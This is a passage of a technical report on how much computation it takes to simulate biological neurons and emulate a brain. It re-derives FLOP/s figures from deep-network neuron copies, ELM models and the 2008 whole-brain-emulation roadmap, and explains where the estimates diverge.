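Much of that total comes from a design choice. Beniaguev and colleagues gave the first layer a long time window mainly because it makes the weights easier to inspect, and they found that accuracy hardly depended on how they divided the window among the layers. But each millisecond of window takes about ten times as many operations in the first layer, which has 1,278 inputs, as in a later layer, which has 128. Moving all but one millisecond of the first layer's window to the later layers would cut the total from 9.2 to 4.2 million (own arithmetic).

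Scaling the direct count for the layer 5 cell up to 639 compartments gives about 6×10^9 FLOP/s for the detailed model, a third of what the deep network trained to copy it needs (own arithmetic). The team says the network substantially reduces computation, but their only evidence is that it runs faster.

### Arriving spikes only

Most of the first layer's multiplications are by zero. Only 10 to 16 spikes arrive per millisecond across 1,278 inputs, so about 99% of the inputs are silent at any moment. A program could skip the silent inputs. Each spike affects 128 units for 35 ms, so it requires 35 × 128 = 4,480 additions and no multiplications.

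At the reference neuron's 10,000 spikes a second, the first layer's computation drops from 11.5 million FLOP per millisecond to 45,000. The whole network's total falls by only 62%, from 1.8×10^10 to 6.9×10^9 FLOP/s, because the later layers' outputs are not sparse in this way and those layers still take 6.9 million FLOP per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be 6.9×10^20 FLOP/s (all own arithmetic).

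Counting this way also changes how much computation removing the NMDA receptors seems to save. If the one-layer network used the past 43 ms of input, as the one tested on the full cell did, it has 7 million weights and takes 1.4×10^10 FLOP/s when the program processes every input, barely less than the seven-layer network takes. When the program processes only arriving spikes, the one-layer network takes about 6×10^7 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the seven-layer figure (own arithmetic).

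The NMDA receptors make the cell much harder for this kind of network to imitate, but they account for only about a tenth of the arithmetic in the detailed model (own calculation).

### Smaller networks for the same cell

Beniaguev's team published its simulated data so that others could look for a more compact model. Spieler and colleagues proposed one, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron. They argued that a convolutional network is poorly suited to copying a neuron because it has to work from a long window of past inputs, whereas a real neuron carries its recent history in its voltages and chemical concentrations.

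The ELM neuron has a set of memory units m that fade at different rates:

m(t) = κ × m(t−1) + λ(1 − κ) × F(s(t), m(t−1))

Here, s holds a trace of each input, which decays over about 5 ms after a spike. F is a small network with one hidden layer that combines the traces with the memory's current contents. κ is the fraction of a memory unit that survives each millisecond, and λ scales the new contribution. A final weighted sum of the memory units gives the spike probability and the voltage.

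With 20 memory units and 40 hidden units, the model has about 53,000 parameters and exceeds an AUC of 0.991, which Spieler's team considers good enough based on the earlier work. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, also exceeds this level, with 266,000 parameters.

A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs in 45 overlapping groups, as if along stretches of dendrite, and passes only the 45 sums to the hidden layer. This reduces the parameter count to 8,104. An even smaller version with 15 memory units has 5,329 parameters.

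The table puts these networks on the same basis as Carlsmith's count. The accuracy scores and parameter counts come from the two teams, and the rest are this report's own calculations. The last three columns assume 10,000 arriving spikes a second.

| Model | Parameters | Spike AUC | FLOP/s, every input every ms | FLOP/s, arriving spikes only | Multiplier | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
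| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 10^7 | 0.9911 | 1.8×10^10 | 6.9×10^9 | 6.9×10^5 | 6.9×10^20 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | over 0.991 | 5.3×10^8 | 2.6×10^7 | 2,600 | 2.6×10^18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | over 0.991 | 1.1×10^8 | 4.2×10^6 | 420 | 4.2×10^17 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 2.5×10^7 | 4.2×10^6 | 420 | 4.2×10^17 |
| Branch-ELM, small | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.7×10^7 | 2.5×10^6 | 250 | 2.5×10^17 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.6×10^6 | 1.5×10^4 | 1.5 | 1.5×10^15 |

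So the multiplier has fallen by a factor of about 1,100 if the program processes every input, or 2,800 if it processes only arriving spikes. The smallest Branch-ELM is still at least as accurate as the convolutional network, with a voltage error of 0.66 mV against 0.71 mV. This Branch-ELM takes about as much arithmetic as a subunit model with a little over 200 subunits.

Skipping silent inputs helps the ELM far more than it helps the convolutional network. The ELM's input traces all decay at the same rate, so a program can merge them into one running total per hidden unit, as it can merge the synapses of a point neuron. Each spike then adds one number to each total. In this form the two larger ELM versions do the same arithmetic, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Grouping the inputs by branch saves parameters, but it saves FLOPs only in a program that processes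 every input.

These are best-case counts. Nobody appears to have published a measured run of the merged version, though Spieler and colleagues say an optimised implementation could need fewer FLOPs than theirs.

Spieler's team also changed parts of the model to see what the fit depends on. The model needed 10 to 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables of a typical point neuron, and at least some had to last about 25 ms. Removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. Adding a nonlinearity to each branch's sum made them slightly worse, which suggests that inputs within a short stretch of dendrite add up almost linearly in this cell.

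The simplest model, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data, reached an AUC of only 0.9117 (last row). A single memory unit with plain addition did a little better, at 0.9255, and its voltage error of 1.60 mV implies that it explained roughly 73% of the variance (own arithmetic). Ujfalussy and colleagues explained about 90% with plain addition in a layer 2/3 cell. The fitting methods differ, but dendritic nonlinearity probably matters more in the larger cell modelled here.

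### What is the figure an upper bound on?

Beniaguev and colleagues say that the size of their network is an upper bound, because their training may have missed a much smaller one. They searched only fully connected and convolutional designs, and each network took two to seven days to train on graphics processors. London said in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* that the team tried many designs and "mostly failed". Three years later, the ELM showed that a much smaller model was enough.

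Before turning to the layer 5 cell, they trained a network on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses as a control. One hidden unit was enough (AUC 0.9971), but it took in the last 80 ms of input from each synapse and so needed 8,000 weights. Running it takes 16,000 FLOP per millisecond, about 3,000 times the roughly 5 FLOP the original model needs. Processing only the spikes that arrive would cut the excess to about fivefold (own arithmetic). Since the method can overstate the computation needed for such a simple neuron by that much, its result for a complicated one can't be taken as the amount the cell itself requires.

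More weights don't reliably produce a better copy, either. The one-layer network that scored 0.9769 on the full cell had about 7 million weights, over a thousand times as many as the small Branch-ELM that scored 0.9915.

The accuracy target of 0.991 is also somewhat arbitrary. It is roughly what the first successful network achieved, and no one derived it from what a brain needs. It may be too strict. The simulated cell always gives the same output for the same input spikes, but a living neuron doesn't, partly because its synapses fail at random. Carlsmith cites a textbook that puts the chance of a single release site responding to a spike anywhere from below 0.1 to above 0.9. He also guesses that only the firing rate matters in many contexts, though not all. If he is right, a brain estimate may not need millisecond accuracy, and a model somewhere between the last two rows of the table would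 be enough.

The choice of inputs could instead make the estimate too low. Druckmann's doubts about random inputs apply here, because the training spikes arrived at random over the whole tree. A cell that receives clustered input might need a larger copy, and the near-linear branches in Branch-ELM might no longer be adequate. There is some evidence against a large effect. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the journal version of the study, reports that the convolutional network generalised well to inputs far outside its training range. No one has shown the same for the 5,329-parameter model, and Branch-ELM gets worse if its groups no longer match the order of the inputs along the dendrites.

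All these figures are upper bounds on the FLOPs needed to copy one simulation of a neuron. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the study compares a model with a model. We can't use it to estimate how many FLOPs it would take to copy the features of a real neuron that the simulation leaves out.

### One neuron, a thousand artificial neurons

Quanta Magazine reported that most of the successful networks used about 1,000 artificial neurons to model one biological neuron. This is roughly right as a count of units, since seven layers of 128 make 896. But people came to cite it as a measure of how much more complex or powerful a real neuron is, an interpretation London warned against in the same article.

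Other ways of comparing the same network with the same cell give very different ratios. The next table shows three, along with the values for the smallest Branch-ELM. The figures are my own calculations, except for the parameter counts.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Small Branch-ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial units | 896 | 45 |
| Parameters | about 10^7 | 5,329 |
| Parameters per simulated input | about 7,200 | 4 |
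| FLOP/s relative to the reference neuron, every input | 1.8×10^6 | 1,700 |
| FLOP/s relative to the reference neuron, arriving spikes only | 6.9×10^5 | 250 |

The ratio of 1,000 does hold in one comparison. An artificial neuron with 10,000 inputs, recomputed in full every millisecond, takes 2×10^7 FLOP/s, and the convolutional network takes about 900 times that (own arithmetic). But brain estimates that start from spikes use 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, not 2×10^7, so multiplying such an estimate by 1,000 to allow for the finding gives a figure well below what this network would take.

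An online discussion shows how easily the conversion to FLOP/s can go wrong. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, suggested that people might be underestimating animal brains by up to about 1,000 times. In reply, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to convert the finding into FLOP/s. He hadn't read the paper, and guessed that the network had 100,000 parameters, each used once per millisecond, which gives 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. He then multiplied by 10^11 neurons and got 10^17 instead of 10^19. The network also has about 100 times as many parameters as he guessed, so his method should have given 10^21. His mistaken total happens to be close to what the smallest Branch-ELM would need.

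### Hard to copy, or able to do more?

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed that, under certain assumptions, the size of the copying network could indicate a neuron's computational power. This is a much stronger claim than the FLOP count, and the experiment doesn't establish it.

Kokotajlo objected that a falling leaf is also hard to simulate. Predicting exactly where it lands takes a great deal of computation, but no one thinks the leaf is a powerful computer, and a rough probability distribution would do for most purposes. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes gave the example of a transistor, which takes three equations with 22 parameters to describe accurately but only needs to be on or off in a digital chip. He expects most of a neuron's extra complexity to be similarly irrelevant to its computation, at least in the parts of the brain behind language and reasoning. He is less confident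 about tiny worms, which have so few neurons that they may have to use every quirk of each one.

Geoffrey Irving, another commenter, pointed out that the study has no control for the reverse case, which would test how many biological neurons it takes to copy an artificial one. That number might also be large, because each kind of neuron is badly suited to imitating the other. He thought this mismatch alone could easily account for a factor of ten. He also saw no reason for the ratio to stay the same in larger systems. Copying a thousand real neurons might take far fewer than a thousand times as many artificial units as copying one, because most of the detail in each cell could average out or go unused.

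St Jules accepted both points and eventually guessed 10 times instead of 1,000. He still saw the result as weak evidence for a powerful neuron, since one or two artificial units could have been enough, which would have ruled that out. That seems right, although the later networks weaken this evidence because they use 45 units instead of 896.

The original paper also gives a reason to doubt that a neuron can do whatever its copy can. An engineer can train all 10 million weights of the network for a new task, but in the team's picture, learning in the cell changes only the synapses, which correspond to the network's input. The deeper layers stay fixed because they represent the cell's physical make-up. The team proposed testing the cell's abilities directly by using the network to find synaptic weights that would make the simulated neuron recognise handwritten digits. Success would show that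 the cell can use its complexity to perform a task, which accurate predictions of its response to random spikes cannot show.

Comparing whole networks is more relevant to a brain estimate, because a brain could in principle use the same arithmetic for more neurons or for more elaborate ones. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of ELM neurons in which researchers can vary the number of neurons and the number of memory units per neuron separately. If the hidden layer has twice as many units as the memory, as in the 2023 model, doubling the memory from 20 to 40 units multiplies the arithmetic per neuron by about 3.5 (own calculation). The extra memory is then a better use of FLOPs only if it improves the network's performance more than having about 3.5 times as many of the simpler neurons would.

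## How did the whole-brain-emulation roadmaps set their figures?

A whole-brain-emulation roadmap describes what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a software copy of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the necessary computing power at eight levels of detail. Their totals run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for a model of every molecule. Each total is the product of three round numbers, few of which come from measurements. The two totals that matter most for neuron models also don't match their stated inputs. The spiking-network total is ten times too low, and the compartment-model total is ten times too high.

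### The eight rows

The levels come from a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a workshop in 2007, and each level adds detail to the one before it. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated each total by multiplying the number of things simulated by the FLOP each one needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. They left question marks for two coarser levels and for a quantum level. The last column is this report's own calculation, which divides each total by 10^11 neurons and compares the result with the reference neuron.

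| Level | Things simulated | FLOP for each | Steps per second | Total (FLOP/s) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^13 connections between groups of neurons | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections between 10^11 neurons | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^3 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^7 |
| Metabolome (small molecules) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^10 |
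| Proteome (proteins) | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^11 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^12 |
| Distribution of complexes | 10^21 states and locations | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^15 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^28 |

The population model has 10^8 groups, which works out to about 1,000 neurons per group (our calculation). It simulates only each group's average activity, so 100 time steps per second are enough. The roadmap gives no source for the number of groups or connections.

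For the spiking network, 10^15 is 10^11 neurons times 10,000 synapses per neuron. There is some evidence for the time step of 1 ms. Certain synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the order in which two spikes arrive, with a precision of under 5 ms, and Sandberg and Bostrom judged that an emulation probably needs a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms, which puts 1 ms at the coarse end. The figure of 10 FLOP looks like Izhikevich's count for simple point neurons, reprinted in the roadmap, which ranges from 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond. But Izhikevich counted FLOP per neuron, and in this row the roadmap seems to apply his count to every synapse.

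From the electrophysiology row onwards, the model includes ion channels. These open in about 0.1 ms, which gives 10^4 steps a second. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that following individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter, or 10^5 to 10^7 steps a second. The row for the distribution of complexes uses 10^6, in the middle of that range.

The chemical rows multiply compartments by substances. In these rows the number of compartments rises from 10^15 to 10^16 without explanation. Most likely, someone took the electrophysiology row's total of 10^16 state variables, at 10 per compartment, and carried it down as if it counted compartments. The allowance of 100 metabolites is in line with the roughly 200 chemical species that the roadmap says are involved in synaptic plasticity. The allowance of 1,000 proteins and metabolites is harder to trace. The roadmap mentions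 a database of 3,000 proteins found at human synapses, many of them probably irrelevant to signalling, and an upper limit of about 35,000 protein types for all neural signalling. The roadmap gives no source for the 10 states per protein or the 100 states or locations.

Each of these concentrations gets 10^3 FLOP per 0.1 ms time step, which looks high. In the direct count for the layer 5 cell, updating the calcium concentration took about 10 FLOP. At 10 FLOP per update, the metabolome row would fall from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP/s (own arithmetic), although substances that react with many others would need more. Many of the concentrations also change slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that gene expression takes minutes to hours, so a program could update it much less often than the voltages, but their proteome row still uses 10^4 steps a second.

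The figure in the last row, for single molecules, is 10^13 times the one above it. The time step of 10^−15 seconds accounts for a factor of 10^9 and the number of molecules for the other 10^4. Carlsmith reports that Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain simulation project, estimated in a 2018 talk that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4×10^29 FLOP/s. That is close to the roadmap's figure for the distribution of complexes but more than 10^13 times lower than its figure for single molecules, so specifying "molecular detail" doesn't determine the total.

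Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". They used the numbers mainly to assign a date to each level, and they thought exact figures were unnecessary because a tenfold error moved a date by only about five years. Anyone who uses the totals as estimates of computing power needs more precision.

### From the spiking network to compartments

The roadmap's total rises by a factor of 10,000 between the spiking network row and the electrophysiology row, which adds dendrites. The number of simulated elements stays the same, because Sandberg and Bostrom took the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments an accurate model needs. The 10^15 synapses therefore became 10^15 compartments, or 10,000 per neuron. Each compartment takes more arithmetic than a connection, at 1,000 FLOP ten thousand times a second rather than 10 FLOP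 a thousand times a second.

Those inputs differ by a factor of 1,000, not 10,000. The discrepancy arises because, as Carlsmith noticed, 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 is 10^19, but the roadmap gives 10^18. This is the only row where the three printed numbers don't multiply to the printed total. Perhaps the 10 FLOP apply to each neuron and each connection takes one, as in the row above. The connections would then need 10^18 FLOP/s and the neurons 10^15, for a total of about 10^18 (own arithmetic). This explanation isn't in the roadmap, so it is a guess.

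Whichever total is right, nearly all of it comes from recomputing synapses that have received no spike. If synapses were counted only when spikes arrive, as for the reference neuron, the total including neurons would fall to about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, 500 times lower than 10^18 (own arithmetic). Sandberg and Bostrom update synapses frequently because their spiking network includes synapses whose state changes between spikes, as they weaken with use and recover. But a program can often calculate such a change when the next spike arrives.

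The electrophysiology row counts its short time step twice. Its printed unit is 10^3 FLOP per *millisecond* per compartment, which is Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, rounded. That count already includes ten steps of 0.1 ms at 120 FLOP each, so it should be multiplied by 1,000 milliseconds per second, not 10^4 steps per second. The corrected total is 10^15 compartments × 1,200 FLOP/ms × 1,000 ms/s = 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the printed one. With both rows recalculated from their stated inputs, adding dendrites multiplies the computation by about 100 instead of 10,000 (own arithmetic).

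An appendix to the roadmap contains the opposite error. It lists 1.2×10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons with 10^4 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each, which treats each compartment's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as 1,200 per second. The roadmap's two figures for nearly the same model therefore differ by a factor of more than 8,000, and the figure its inputs support lies between them. The appendix's memory figure for this model, 1.12×10^28 bits, is also wrong, since fourteen one-byte values per compartment make 1.12×10^17 bits (own arithmetic).

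Later writers have had trouble with the same Izhikevich count. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) starts with 1,000 synapses per neuron at 10 spikes a second, which gives 10^9 FLOP/s for a fruit fly. It then proposes multiplying this by the resources needed to simulate each neuron, for which it quotes 1.2×10^6 FLOP/s. Both figures are already rates, so their product isn't one. Read as FLOP/s, it would be about 10^15. Simulating the fly's roughly 10^5 neurons at 1.2×10^6 FLOP/s each would take about 10^11 FLOP/s (own arithmetic), unless each neuron had thousands of compartments.

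Despite the double counting, the roadmap's figure per compartment (10^3 × 10^4 = 10^7 FLOP/s) is about the same as the direct count for the layer 5 cell. The error happens to make up for that cell's extra channels and shorter time step. The roadmap's total of 10^22 FLOP/s is higher than the direct count's 2×10^20 because the roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron rather than about 200 (own arithmetic).

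The assumption of one compartment per synapse therefore matters more than either slip, and the roadmap's discussion only partly supports it. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a common guideline that a compartment should be a tenth to a twentieth of the distance over which a voltage fades along the dendrite, which makes compartments 100 to 200 µm long. Where branches are close together, modellers may need compartments of 10 µm or less. Even at 10 µm, 10,000 compartments would cover 10 cm of cable (own arithmetic), several times the total dendrite length of a large layer 5 cell. Most of the compartments would have to be in the axon's branches, which Hay and colleagues reduced to a short stub.

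### Asking the workshop

The roadmap takes the level of detail that an emulation needs from an informal poll of experts, rather than deriving it. The poll took place in May 2007, when the Future of Humanity Institute, where both authors worked, invited experts to Oxford for two days. The consensus seemed to lie between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that some elements might need the detail of protein complexes at first, though a mature emulation could mostly run at the level of spikes or compartments.

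The consensus corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s in the processing table. However, the participants were choosing a level of biological detail, and the FLOP figures have all the problems just described. The range is also wide for a consensus, spanning seven orders of magnitude. Fiala, for example, thought that capturing what makes an individual brain distinctive would require at least a spiking network, but that capturing all the effects of ion channels, internal chemistry and unreliable synapses would probably require the metabolome level or deeper. Others thought that even individual traits would require modeling neurons as compartments.

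The roadmap names thirteen participants, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord. Four of them (Fiala, Eugene Leitl, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas) had published estimates of the brain's computing power or memory, which the roadmap lists in an appendix. Carlsmith thinks strong selection effects probably determined who attended. People who travel to a workshop on brain emulation are likely to think it feasible, which would make them less likely to say that it requires an unattainable level of detail. But their interest in copying individuals could lead them to choose more detail than a brain's tasks require. The poll records what some early enthusiasts expected and can't establish which row is right.

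Carlsmith's own consultations have a similar weakness. He didn't seek a representative sample, and he says his way of finding experts plausibly favoured people sympathetic to low FLOP/s requirements.

### The 2025 update

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap. They describe neuron models ranging from integrate-and-fire units to Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and synapse models ranging from fixed weights to weights that change with the synapse's history of spikes. They deliberately leave out detailed treatment of gene expression and proteins, so their review is little help in checking the rows of the roadmap's table that cover chemistry.

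The newer mouse estimate, about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes, can be compared with the spiking-network row. Sandberg and Bostrom reckoned that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human and that computation scales with synapses. Their spiking network for a mouse would then need 10^15 FLOP/s and 8 terabytes, and their compartment model 10^19 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes (own arithmetic). The newer estimate is somewhat below the spiking-network figures, and its computing power is 100,000 times lower than the compartment model's.

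The two reports differ on what limits a simulation. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that storing a brain model looked feasible and that running it in real time was the more serious problem. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues saw memory and the links between processors as the tighter limit for mammals. This is partly because graphics processors have taken over from specialised supercomputers, so one device can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. The main limit also depends on which neuron model is used.

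In the roadmap's figures, moving from a spiking model to a compartment model raises the memory needed for a human brain only from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes, but it raises the FLOP/s 10,000-fold. If each processor has 288 gigabytes of memory and performs 10^14 FLOP/s, a mouse-sized spiking network would need 28 processors to hold the model and only 10 to run it in real time. A mouse-sized compartment model would need 35 to hold it and 100,000 to run it in real time (own arithmetic). The 2025 finding is therefore expected for simple neurons, but it would reverse for real-time runs at the roadmap's level of dendritic detail. Memory can still be the limit for slower runs, because slowing the simulation reduces the FLOP/s it needs but not the memory.

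The computer has to read the model as well as store it. A program that updated every synapse of a human spiking network each millisecond would read all 8,000 terabytes a thousand times a second, or 8×10^18 bytes a second. Updating each synapse only when it receives a spike, at one spike a second, would cut this to 8×10^15 bytes a second (own arithmetic). Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this problem. They described communication between processors as a major bottleneck for densely connected networks, and found that memory per dollar improved tenfold in under 5 years, while access times took almost 19 years to improve as much.

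Researchers have made little progress in determining which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central, unresolved question. Their list of candidates includes direct electrical connections between neurons, particular proteins, chemicals that modulate whole groups of neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed finding out by building a model at the highest possible resolution and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changed. The 2025 report recommends something similar in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same animal.

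Data of that kind are scarce, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider this a more fundamental limit than hardware. The scarcity also matters for the FLOP figures, because the electrophysiology row assumes that someone can supply the channel densities of 10^15 compartments. Without them, a computer with 10^22 FLOP/s could run a very detailed model, but the model would not reproduce any particular brain.

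### Why copying a brain takes more than matching it

Carlsmith's main range for matching the brain's task performance, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, lies entirely below the roadmap's spiking-network row. Some of the gap arises because the roadmap counts updates to synapses even when they are inactive, but much of it arises because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as its task performance.

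If a circuit of a million neurons performs a calculation that a short program could do, a task-functional model can use the program, while an emulation has to run the million neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria become more demanding at higher levels. A species-generic emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning. An individual emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. The criterion closest to Carlsmith's standard is an emulation that could do a normal human job, but they set it aside, along with consciousness and personal identity. The roadmap therefore did not try to estimate the FLOP/s needed for task performance.

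The roadmap also substitutes computation for understanding. Emulation appeals to Sandberg and Bostrom because an engineer needs to know how the parts of a brain behave but not what the whole is computing. Someone who doesn't know what a circuit does can't tell which of its details are safe to drop, and so has to keep them. For this reason, they expected early emulations to need more detail than later ones, and the roadmap aims to predict the *first* successful one. The figures in its higher rows therefore partly allow for detail that may prove unnecessary.

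Such an allowance can be very large, as it is for computers. A software emulator for an old games console reproduces what the processor does to the stored bits and ignores the electronics. Someone who didn't know about the bits would have to simulate the currents in every transistor to get the same game, which would take vastly more computation. Carlsmith similarly argues that estimating a familiar computer's FLOP/s from its low-level components would give a figure far above its real capacity. He cites this and the overheads of emulation as reasons to think that even fairly brain-like models might need less than 10^13 FLOP/s.

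In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a separate estimate for each of the two standards. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts that he multiplied 10^16 synaptic events a second by 1,000 calculations per event to get 10^19 calculations a second for emulating the brain. He thought 10^16 would be enough for a system that did the same job as each brain region, because working models of brain regions had needed far less computation than their neurons seemed to imply. The thousandfold difference is only as reliable as its inputs, but it shows how much one author's estimate changed with the standard.

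How much more compute an emulation needs depends on how much detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom assume *scale separation*, meaning that above some level, larger events don't depend on the details of smaller ones. They give the example of a laser, where physicists can predict how the light builds up without following each atom. If the brain has such a cut-off at the synapse, a simple rule could replace the synapse's chemistry, and the chemical rows would be irrelevant even to a strict emulation. If the brain has no cut-off at any level, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. Until someone finds the cut-off, "the FLOP/s for an emulation" has no single value. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for any standard that requires a model to be brain-like without specifying how brain-like.

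The roadmap cites evidence for a fairly high cut-off, at least for tasks. In a 2006 review, Andreas Herz and colleagues held that models with only a few compartments can achieve most task-specific computation of known biological relevance, though some nonlinear dendritic processing may be an exception. With 10 compartments per neuron instead of 10,000, and the same 10^7 FLOP/s per compartment, the electrophysiology row would come to 10^19 FLOP/s instead of 10^22 (own arithmetic).

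## Which modelling choices produce the spread?

Estimates from models without chemistry run from 10^13 to 10^24 FLOP/s. Of those eleven powers of ten, 3.7 come from Carlsmith's conversion of running time into FLOPs, 3.2 from giving every neuron a full dendritic tree, and 2 from using the Hodgkin-Huxley model instead of a simpler point neuron. Another 2 come from uncertainty about how many synapses there are and how often spikes reach them (own arithmetic). The choice between doing the arithmetic when a spike occurs and doing it at every time step changes the count by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the brain's low firing rates, but it barely shows up in this breakdown because two large effects cancel.

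### The estimates side by side

The table breaks the main estimates into the same three factors. The multiplier is each estimate's total divided by 10^15, the figure for 10^11 reference neurons. The ReLU, a function common in artificial neural networks, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The conversions to these columns are this report's own calculations.

| Estimate | Things modelled | Updates per second | FLOP per update | Total (FLOP/s) | Multiplier |
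|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses, Carlsmith's low end | 10^14 synapses | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 | 0.01 |
| ReLU every 10 ms | 10^11 neurons | 10^2 | 1 | 10^13 | 0.01 |
| Reference neuron | 10^15 synapses | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Izhikevich | 10^11 neurons | 10^3 | 13 | 1.3×10^15 | 1.3 |
| Sarpeshkar, synapses | 2.4×10^14 synapses | 5 | 50 | 6×10^16 | 60 |
| Spikes through synapses, Carlsmith's high end | 10^15 synapses | 1 | 100 | 10^17 | 100 |
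| 100 subunits per neuron | 10^13 subunits | 10^3 | 11 | 1.1×10^17 | 110 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 10^11 neurons | 10^4 | 120 | 1.2×10^17 | 120 |
| Small Branch-ELM | 10^11 neurons | 10^3 | 2,500 | 2.5×10^17 | 250 |
| 2008 roadmap, spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 1 (printed as 10) | 10^18 | 10^3 |
| Layer 5 cell, direct count | 2×10^13 compartments | 4×10^4 | 250 | 2×10^20 | 2×10^5 |
| Convolutional copy of the layer 5 cell | 10^11 neurons | 10^3 | 1.8×10^7 | 1.8×10^21 | 1.8×10^6 |
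| 2008 roadmap, electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^22 | 10^7 |
| Layer 5 cell, from running times | 10^11 neurons | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^24 | 10^9 |
| 2008 roadmap, metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^25 | 10^10 |

The ReLU, Izhikevich, Hodgkin-Huxley and subunit rows leave out the arithmetic for synaptic input, while the direct count and the copies of the layer 5 cell include it. Few rows include learning, though Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOP include an allowance for it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone agrees that the brain's signalling can be divided into fast signalling between neurons, learning, and other mechanisms such as glia. Most of the table covers only the first.

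Splitting a total into its factors shows which one made it large. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's totals of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The last is 10^7 times the first because it is based on a thousand times as many simulated units, ten times as many updates per unit and a thousand times as many FLOP per update. The next table splits other gaps in the same way, in powers of ten (own arithmetic).

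| From | To | Things modelled | Updates per second | FLOP per update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference neuron | Carlsmith's low end | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Reference neuron | Izhikevich | −4 | +3 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Reference neuron | Roadmap, spiking network | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Izhikevich | Hodgkin-Huxley | 0 | +1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Layer 5, direct count | +2.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +3.2 |
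| Layer 5, direct count | Roadmap, electrophysiology | +1.7 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Layer 5, direct count | Layer 5, from running times | – | – | – | +3.7 |
| Izhikevich | Convolutional copy | 0 | 0 | +6.1 | +6.1 |
| Convolutional copy | Small Branch-ELM | 0 | 0 | −3.9 | −3.9 |

Different columns explain different parts of the spread. The number of compartments accounts for most of the increase from a point neuron to a tree, and FLOP per update accounts for all of the increase from a point neuron to a deep network. The estimate from running times can't be broken down this way, because Carlsmith multiplied a whole network's FLOPs by a rounded speed ratio. The Izhikevich model gives nearly the same total as the reference neuron, although it has a ten-thousandth as many units and updates each one a thousand times as often.

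### Per spike or per time step

A neuron that fires once a second passes through 1,000 steps of 1 ms for every spike it sends. At 0.1 Hz it passes through 10,000. Computing the firing decision at every step, instead of once per output spike, therefore adds three to four powers of ten to its FLOPs. Synapses outnumber neurons by the same three to four powers of ten, so on average

neuron updates ÷ spikes through synapses = steps per output spike ÷ synapses per neuron

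With 1 ms steps, the ratio of neuron updates to spikes arriving at synapses ranges from 0.1 (at 1 Hz and 10,000 synapses per neuron) to 10 (at 0.1 Hz and 1,000 synapses per neuron). An Izhikevich update takes 13 FLOP, so if each arriving spike takes one FLOP, updating the neurons takes 1.3 to 130 times as many FLOPs as processing the spikes (own arithmetic). Carlsmith estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synapses and the same range for firing decisions.

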